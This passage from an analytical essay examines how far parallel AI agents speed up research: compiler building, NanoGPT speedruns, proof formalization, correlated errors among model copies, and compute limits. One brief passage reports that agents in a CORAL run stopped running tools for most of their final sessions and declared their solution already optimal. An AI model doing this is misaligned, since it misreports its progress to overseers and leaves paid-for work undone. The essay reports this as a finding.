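A larger project shows how the useful number of agents can change while the agents stay the same. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no internet access, and none of them was in charge.

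Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder and merged its changes into the common version when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

The work was easy to divide as long as the compiler had many separate faults, because each agent could pick a different failing test from hundreds of independent ones. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

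Then they tried to compile Linux, an operating system whose core is a single very large program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' changes. Running 16 agents no longer helped, because they were all doing the same task.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to handle Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the fault was in those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC.

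Suppose the new compiler miscompiles 40 of 2,000 files. Agents that use it for every file all get stuck on the same fault. If 16 agents each use it for 50 random files instead, each agent will have one miscompiled file on average, and the agents will mostly have different ones. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

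The test program is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. It let 16 agents do useful work on a task that had needed only one, without any change to the model. But it relied on a finished compiler. Researchers looking for a new training method have no finished version to compare with, although they can do something similar by putting one new part at a time into an older program that works.

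The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, but it has serious limitations. On one of these processors, it relies on GCC to compile the code for an early stage of Linux's startup, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off.

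Coordination also became harder as the code grew. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests. Carlini reports no run with one agent or with four, so the speedup from using 16 is unknown.

### How much faster agents do research

SkyPilot reports a ninefold speedup from giving one agent 16 chips in its trial with Karpathy's AutoResearch. The speedup is the ratio of the two runs' experiments per hour, and SkyPilot only simulated the slower run, which would have taken about 72 hours.

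This estimate may be too high, because an agent with one chip sees each result before it chooses the next experiment and could skip many that the faster agent ran. It may also be too low. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one chip might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no improvement and given up on width, even though widening the model turned out to be the most valuable change to its design. Only a real run with one chip could settle this. The gains shrank quickly. The first 200 experiments brought about three quarters of the total improvement, and the last 210 brought almost none.

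Zhang and colleagues made a more informative comparison by running the same tasks with different numbers of agents. In their system, a coordinating agent reads a summary of all the results and gives each worker a specific experiment. One task was to make a short program use as few processor cycles as possible, and the other four were large software projects. Every group size had the same total budget of a billion tokens for the short program and 700 million for each project. The averages for the four projects are calculated from the separate scores.

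| Workers | Short program: cycles | Hours | Software projects: average score | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

All four groups got almost the same result on the short program, so the times give the speedup directly. Fifteen workers were 6.6 times as fast as one, a λ of about 0.70. Most of this gain came from the first seven workers. Fifteen workers were only 1.24 times as fast as seven, a λ of about 0.28, possibly because the coordinator plans in rounds, so workers that finish early may have to wait for slower ones.

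The larger groups took time to catch up. After a quarter of the budget, seven workers had only got down to 1,488 cycles, while a single worker had reached 1,151. By then, each of the seven had made far fewer successive attempts than the single worker. The disadvantage disappeared over the full run, which suggests that the budget was large compared with the number of dependent steps the task required.

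On the software projects, 15 workers were 7.3 times as fast as one, but the scores are too irregular to show how group size affected quality. On one project, groups of 1, 3, 7 and 15 scored 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. Each group size was run only once, so much of this variation is probably chance.

### Agents that repeat each other's work

Zhang and colleagues also searched the logs for duplicated work and found a clear case in CORAL, another system, where agents choose their own tasks and share notes. Four agents were rewriting a program library in assembly language, which is very close to a processor's own instructions. Two added the same feature two minutes apart, with nearly identical code and the same score. Both noticed the overlap, and one posted a note claiming the next feature. The other had last checked the notes before this claim appeared, so it built that feature too. The two agents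 duplicated both features within 13 minutes.

Duplication was just as obvious when Zhang and colleagues withheld the coordinator's instructions from the workers in their own system. The coordinator had proposed three different tasks, but all three workers independently chose to add the same feature to the same code, and none improved the score. The same thing happened both times they repeated the experiment. These are selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues did not count how often agents duplicate work.

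Without the coordinator's instructions, progress over the next 100 million tokens was 10% to 84% lower, depending on the task and the starting point. The coordinator used at most about 0.5% of the tokens and 2.3% of the money spent on models. Coordination therefore added very little to token use and spending in groups of this size, at least on tasks where a program can score every attempt.

Giving workers more information did not have the same effect. When every worker could read the full record and everyone else's current code, the short program ended at 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 when each worker saw only its own task and results. Only one full run used the extra information, but shorter runs differed in the same direction. Agents have to process whatever they read, so a complete shared record can take more work to process than it saves.

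Agents can also stop working on the problem. In one CORAL run, the agents found their last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued to a billion tokens. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, they ran no tools, and many of them declared that their solution was already optimal.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Several groups have tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where their results can be compared with human records. In May 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on the track scored by number of training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The agents relied heavily on methods people had published, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In a separate phase that required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve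 on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that August, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started at 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Almost every model found the same successful ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The strongest models stood out by running better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and retried ideas that had failed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

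These runs also allow a rough comparison between working longer and making more attempts. Fable 5's best run had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, and it cut another 284 steps over the following week or so. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. If results are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps, so the best of 100 one-day runs would be about 120 steps better than the average one. Continuing one good run for a week saved more steps than 100 separate attempts would have. This estimate assumes that Fable 5's runs vary as much as other models' do, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model.

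Prime Intellect also mentions a trial in which METR ran six agents on the track that measures training time, each for up to five days and $10,000, and compared their cost with that of human work. The comparison gives each agent an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below this budget. An agent has a horizon only if it starts out cheaper than a human and its returns then fall faster than the human's.

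The human figures in the comparison come partly from interviews with two prolific contributors to the speedrun. Their answers imply that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as the record fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5.

The agents' returns fell much faster. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in repeated tests. The best two models were Claude Opus 4.8, which improved the record by about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, which improved it by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

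The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If human work costs $1,000 per 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also used their chips inefficiently, and experiments made up most of their costs.

The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it soon uses them up. A second copy that starts from the improved program then finds little more, so returns fall even though the second run costs as much as the first. Humans kept finding other kinds of improvement, such as changes to the network design. The newer Fable 5 did much better on the other track, so this limit may be changing quickly.

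### Thousands of agents in mathematics

The largest groups of agents so far have worked on mathematics. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours, according to Live Science. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. The proof's independence from earlier work is in dispute.

Other groups have translated known proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its agents did this in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose first proof, from 1995, ran to 129 pages. The agents wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had translated the proof of the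 classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long, in 24 days.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so f in the formula for repeated sampling is close to zero. If one agent in 10,000 finds a proof, the checker can identify it, and nobody has to read the other 9,999 attempts. Agents can also use each other's theorems without trusting each other or studying the proofs.

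A checker can also shorten the critical path. Suppose a proof is a chain of ten theorems, each of which takes a day to prove and relies on the one before. If the agents know the statements of all ten theorems in advance, one agent can assume the fourth and prove the fifth from it while another proves the fourth. Working this way, the agents finish all ten in one day instead of ten. If the fourth theorem turns out to be false as stated, the agents have to correct it and may have to redo whatever relied on it.

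Proofs are also easier to combine than changes to a training program, because a correct theorem stays correct when somebody adds another one, while two improvements to a model can cancel each other out. A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, so people still have to examine the definitions and the final theorem.

These advantages are greatest when a proof already exists, because the agents can see which intermediate theorems they need. For a new result such as the one on Navier–Stokes, someone first has to find a promising approach, and a checker can't determine whether an unfinished approach will succeed. The advantages are smaller still in most AI research, because its results come from noisy experiments that take time to run.

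Two runs on Fermat's Last Theorem come closest to a comparison of group sizes. Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents produced the proof in September and that a team of 1,000 reproduced it for the model's November release. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, the second run took 30 hours, with one agent leading the other 999. That run was almost nine times as fast as the first.

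If "dozens" means about 50, the second team was 20 times as large, and λ would be about 0.73. But the second team also had a newer model and different tools, including a shared database, so the larger number of agents may explain only part of the improvement. No one seems to have published a run of the same task with the same model and tools but fewer agents, for Fermat's Last Theorem or for the other two projects. Without such a run, nobody can tell whether 1,000 agents would have found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, in 880 hours, or not at all.

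## Copies of one model: easier coordination, less diversity

Copies of one AI system start out identical, while human researchers differ in training, knowledge and taste. This makes copies easier to organize than people, but they also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

### Why copies may coordinate better

Trammell argues that new copies need no onboarding because they can start with the same training and context (the text a model is working from). Copies also share code and logs directly, and they have no careers to advance, so they lack one of the reasons human scientists withhold results from each other.

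A company can also copy an agent together with what it has learned. If an agent spends a week getting to know a large program, a thousand copies can start from that point the next day. Teaching a thousand people the same things could take a thousand person-weeks.

Experiments support some of this. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten agents improve an entry in OpenAI's contest for 16-megabyte language models. Each agent worked on one part of the training program and read a log of earlier trials before proposing the next. The agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials. Without the log, they found three, and none in the last 125 trials. They also hit a time limit in 62% of trials, compared with 19% with the log, because they didn't know the best program was already close to it. This comparison probably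 overstates the value of sharing, since removing the log also removed each agent's record of its own earlier trials.

Copying an agent partway through a task can help too. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) periodically split an agent into several copies, let them run for a fixed time and continued from the best one. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, the average normalized score was 44% higher than when they kept the best of several independent runs with the same total computing power. Each copy inherited the agent's files but started a new conversation, which was meant to help it escape the kind of solution the agent had settled on. Copying an agent's entire memory may therefore be a mistake, because the copies would inherit its bad habits.

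Coordination does not always help agents achieve more with the same number of tokens. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies security risks, used the company's Mythos Preview model to look for software vulnerabilities. Independent agents, each assigned a place to search, found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. A coordinating group, whose members specialized and built their own tools, found 266 using 27 million tokens. But about half of the 266 were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Inside those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient.

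None of these experiments tested whether a lack of rivalry helps. Identical training also doesn't divide up the work. If copies with the same context always made the same choice, a thousand of them would all start the same experiment. A shared log only partly solves this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it doesn't reliably show what another agent is about to try.

### How many independent workers a group is worth

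Suppose n copies each estimate how much a change would improve a model, and a laboratory averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n−1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when m is

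effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

When the correlation ρ between copies' errors is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent workers, an example that *Odds Law* (2026) also gives. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number of independent workers can never exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. Averaging removes the errors that differ between copies, but not the error they all share.

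The formula applies when a group combines judgments on the same question, for example by averaging forecasts of an experiment's result. It does not apply when a group divides up known work. A thousand copies that each fix a different fault do a thousand times as much work as one, even if they would all have fixed any given fault the same way. The formula also does not apply when one right answer is enough and a reliable checker can recognize it.

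*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 agents based on small models. On competition mathematics, the share of problems that at least one agent solved rose from 30% with one agent to 47% with 30. On rough numerical estimates, averaging 30 answers raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth only from 31.6% to 33.4%. Errors that a model repeated every time accounted for about 87% of the squared error. If we use 0.87 as the correlation between agents' errors, 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

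Research involves both running experiments and choosing which ones to run. Copies of one model can divide a list of a thousand experiments among themselves without losing anything by being similar. But if they also vote on which ideas belong on the list, they may all reject the same good one because their errors are correlated.

### How similar models' errors and answers are

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

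The same calculation for human judges gave 4.0 to 5.8, but Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose. A mistake that most people share would therefore count as correct, which makes human errors look more independent than they are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so 33% is a low baseline. More importantly, accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Mixing models may therefore help less as models improve.

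Correlations vary a lot between models and subjects. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports values of roughly 0.24 to 0.85 for open-weight models of different families. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote at those correlations would be wrong 4% to 18% of the time, however many agents took part. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics among leading models from four companies.

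Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated questions score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

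Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question look alike even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat ideas, but less than the original scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from models, 80% used a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

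*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) compares models' and people's ideas for new products for college students. The models' ideas were seven times more likely to rank in the top 10% by how willing people were to buy the product, but they were less diverse.

### The diversity of research ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for questions from recent scientific papers. Models that answer immediately proposed very similar hypotheses. Models that reason before answering covered a wider range, so newer models may be less alike than older ones. But every model was less likely than human scientists to propose that something has no effect, and running more copies would not correct this shared bias.

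AI research agents show a similar pattern. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes more than 20 runs on one machine-learning task in which every method followed the same template, though the agents gave their methods different names. However, Cai and colleagues found that independent runs of one agent often settled on different kinds of solution and reached quite different scores. Both findings can be true, because two runs may share a general approach but differ in details that affect the score.

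Discussion among agents does not necessarily produce more variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so total diversity rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Each group discussed a topic and then wrote a single proposal, so the study shows that larger discussions did little to make the proposals more varied. It does not show how varied the ideas of seven agents working separately would have been.

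*FML-bench* (2025) found that, among research agents based on the same model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to do better. Among agents based on different models, variety mattered less than skills such as reasoning and writing code.

### Giving copies different directions

Assigning each copy its own direction has worked best so far. Ning and colleagues compared their ten specialists with ten agents given the same instructions and with a single agent. All three arrangements used a shared log and ran 200 trials. The effective number of ideas counts groups of similar proposals and gives less weight to rare groups.

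| | Ten specialists | Ten identical agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 135 | 41 | 62 |
| Improvements found | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Total reduction in error score | 0.73% | 0.60% | 0.52% |
| Trials per hour | 18.2 | 16.8 | 2.3 |

Ten identical agents produced fewer distinct ideas than one agent working alone. They still reached a slightly better score more than seven times as fast, so their lack of variety did not cancel the benefit of working in parallel. Each arrangement ran only once, and a program grouped the ideas by their wording, which may exaggerate the variety of ideas from agents with different instructions.

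Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. The nine copies reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours when they had different starting points. When they all had the same starting point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and scored somewhat below 0.7, almost three times the human score.

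The directions could be vague, such as a suggestion to change the weighting of the training data. A detailed workflow made the results much worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, so the copies may have found methods that suited only the models they were testing.

People can easily write nine directions, but a million copies would need a million different tasks or a system that keeps generating them. A coordinating agent can assign the tasks, but its blind spots then affect the whole group.

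### Different prompts, models and training

Changing the prompt is easier, but its effects are less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid what most models would write. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. The strongest cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

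Giving agents different personas has had mixed results. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), research ideas were most diverse when the agent proposing them had a specialist's persona. Chen and colleagues found the most diversity in groups of equals with junior personas and the least in groups of experts from different fields, which they blame on the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Having a model think in different languages before it answers in English made its answers more diverse in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

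Combining different models helps with some tasks. Ulrich found that pooling product ideas from several companies' models, or giving one model varied personas or constraints, raised diversity almost to the human level. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, a mixed group of five models made better numerical estimates than any of its members, but mixed groups did not beat their best member on questions with one right answer. A laboratory whose own model is much better than the others may lose more in quality than it gains in variety by adding them.

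Developers can also train a model to be more original. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that such training raised a small model's coverage of seven types of research from 0.74 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. This makes the model's proposals more varied, but copies of it still share the same judgment.

### Whether AI teams could become more diverse than human ones

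Trammell thinks AI teams today are much less diverse than human teams and calls this "a severe limitation". In Trammell's example, a hundred copies of Einstein could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than just Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently from each other. But Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Developers could fine-tune copies differently or let each learn from different experience.

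The evidence on product ideas and on judging sentences supports the view that AI is less diverse today, but it doesn't directly compare research teams. The prediction is plausible but untested. Most of the remedies change the copies' instructions, and none of these studies trained copies of one strong model in different ways and then had them do research together.

Such training would also give up some advantages of identical copies. Each version would need its own training run, and a laboratory could no longer assume that what works for one version works for the others. Different wording or specialties would not be enough, because the benefit of combining the copies' judgments depends on whether they make different mistakes.

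A thousand copies would match 500 independent judges only if the correlation between their errors fell to about 0.001. The lowest average correlation in Kohli's tests, across nine different models, was 0.33. Kohli's human judges were also far from independent, so AI teams could overtake human teams with a much smaller drop in correlation.

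## A fixed compute budget shared by many researchers

A laboratory could give every copy of its model a different idea to test, but the copies would still have to share the laboratory's chips. Suppose the chips can run K experiments at once and each takes t hours. The laboratory finishes K/t experiments an hour, or 25 if K is 100 and t is 4.

Researchers also need time to prepare each experiment and study the result. If this takes h hours of work, N researchers can handle N/h experiments an hour, so

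experiments per hour = min(N/h, K/t)

If h is 8, then 200 researchers keep all the chips busy. Hiring 1,800 more would not add a single experiment, but it would let the laboratory spend 80 hours of work on each one instead of 8. (The ceiling that Trammell describes is a separate limit, which would apply even with unlimited chips.)

AI researchers can reach the limit quickly. In SkyPilot's trial, one agent used about 60% of the capacity of 16 chips.

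### Getting more out of each experiment

Once the chips are fully used, extra researchers can speed up progress only by making the average experiment more useful or less compute-intensive. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed how much could be gained this way in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They imagined AI coders that matched a company's best engineer in skill, worked 30 times as fast, and outnumbered its researchers 30 to 1.

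| Effect of the AI coders | Guessed change in pace |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from changing how companies divide their chips. A team can't use many chips while it is writing code, so giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast today. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and the same change might make it five times as fast.

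Together, the guesses in the table imply a speedup of about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for AI systems that also choose experiments as well as the best human researchers. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, based mostly on surveys. The separate gains probably overlap, since better planning would eliminate some of the experiments that bugs would otherwise have ruined.

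### How small an experiment can be

A laboratory can also run more experiments by making each one smaller, though the results are then less reliable. The table shows this trade-off for a laboratory with 100,000 chip-hours that keeps the best idea it finds. The correlations are invented, and the last column uses the earlier formula for selection with an imperfect test.

| Chip-hours per experiment | Experiments | Correlation with the full-size result | Expected true gain, in standard deviations |
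|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

In this example, the laboratory gains a lot by going from 10 experiments to 100, gains nothing more by going to 1,000, and loses by going to 10,000.

Small experiments can make a method look worse or better than it would at large scale. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers helps GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2. Other methods work only at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

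### Three companies with the same compute

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to explore how much progress would speed up if a company had far more and far better researchers but no more chips. Each company has 10 million H100-years of compute in total, where an H100-year is the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

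| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | similar to a leading AI company | world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years per researcher | 12,500 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

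AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. In one calendar year, they do 50 years of thinking, and the company's 10 million chips do as much work as 200,000 chips would do in 50 years. Running the researchers would take about a fifth of the chips, leaving each researcher about 40 H100-years for experiments.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If so, NormalCorp makes at least ten times as much progress with the same compute. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar: thinking time again grows 50-fold, the researchers are again better, and their number grows 50-fold instead of fivefold. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp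 would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up progress only a little.

The argument depends on symmetry between taking researchers away and adding them. Greenblatt defends this by imagining aliens who have the same compute as us but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers only match our median ones. Our researchers would look to them much as AutomatedCorp's look to us. The aliens would be wrong to assume that faster and better researchers could hardly help, and we would need a specific reason to think the benefits run out at our own level.

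Greenblatt allowed for diminishing returns by making the increase in the number of researchers larger than the decrease. A fivefold change at λ = 0.7 and a 50-fold change at λ = 0.3 both change effective labour about threefold.

### Reasons to doubt the symmetry

Companies may already have roughly the right balance between researchers and chips, in which case a large increase in only one of them would add little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat harvest, but a hundred times as much water would barely increase it. Greenblatt replies that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless, so the field cannot depend on a narrow range of ratios between compute and researchers.

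A commenter on the essay objects that this growth took years, during which the field adapted. SlowCorp has to use methods developed for a very different balance of researchers and compute, and its week is too short for an ordinary large training run. If researchers had always been this scarce, AI companies would have automated more of the work earlier and learned to train large models in a day. That version of SlowCorp would do better, though nobody can say by how much. I find no answer to this in the argument from symmetry, since the tenfold guess combines the effect of scarce labour with the effect of unsuitable methods.

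Another objection is that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the growth in chip supply since 2012 has not made such experiments more plentiful. Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a final model trained with about a thousandth of the compute, so that experiments near that size would need far less compute. This would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times as fast could soon recover.

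### Faster thinking and more researchers

AutomatedCorp's researchers are both faster and more numerous, and the two advantages have different effects. Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours thinking and coding before each four-hour experiment and needs each result to plan the next one. Each step then takes 20 hours. A researcher who thinks and codes 30 times as fast would need about 4.5 hours. That is a 4.4-fold speedup, and even unlimited thinking and coding speed couldn't raise it above fivefold. Thirty ordinary researchers would still need 20 hours per step unless they could divide up the thinking.

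The order in which results arrive matters even when chips limit the number of experiments. If the laboratory can run only one experiment at a time, thirty ordinary researchers finish one every four hours, slightly more often than the single fast researcher. But about 25 of their experiments are waiting to run at any time, and each waits about 100 hours. Unless the researchers keep revising their plans, they run each experiment without using the roughly 25 results that arrive during its wait. The fast researcher knows all the earlier results when planning each experiment.

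Extra speed also avoids the penalty for parallel work that λ measures.

The AutomatedCorp comparison makes it easy to forget that experiments don't speed up. A company with 50 years could spend five of them training one model on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the training can be split across that many chips. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore the advantage of longer training runs, but that is hard to do while picturing 50 years of research.

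### What researchers expect

Someone who thinks ten times as fast with the same chips has a tenth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore used a poll that asked researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their usual pace, which implies that researchers who think ten times as fast would progress six times as fast.

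Only six people answered the informal Slack poll, and their answers ranged from 20% of the usual pace to no slowdown. All six worked on AI safety, which may need less compute than developing the largest models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guessed that researchers at leading companies would work at 40% of their usual pace, and at 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who thought 30 times as fast would then make progress about seven times as fast. Extending the poll's median in the same way gives about 14 times.

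The poll can also be used to check roughly whether slowing researchers down hurts progress as much as speeding them up helps. The six expected ten times the compute to make them only 1.18 times as fast. Researchers who think ten times more slowly have ten times the compute per hour of thinking, so they would make about 12% of normal progress. By these answers, slowing researchers down tenfold makes progress 8.5 times slower, while speeding them up tenfold makes it six times faster. However, 185 people in a Twitter poll expected extra compute to help more. Their median answer was towards the upper end of 1.2 to 2 times as fast, which would make the two effects about equal.

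In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the scenario it later used in its forecast, in which 30 AI copies of each employee think 30 times as fast.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
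| 4 | 3 years in 0.3, 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Forethought summarizes the range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

They disagreed even more about where the gains would come from. Estimates of the benefit of bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, and estimates for better allocation of people and chips ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, direct estimates of the total gain average a factor of about 5, but multiplying each person's separate estimates gives an average of about 14.

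These numbers are weak evidence. Forethought found the five through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also let compute for experiments keep growing at its recent rate and provided extra chips to run the copies. The five would presumably have given lower estimates for a fixed compute budget.

### One formula for labour and compute

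Forecasters can combine diminishing returns to parallel work with the need for compute in one formula. In the version that Forethought uses to estimate the initial speedup,

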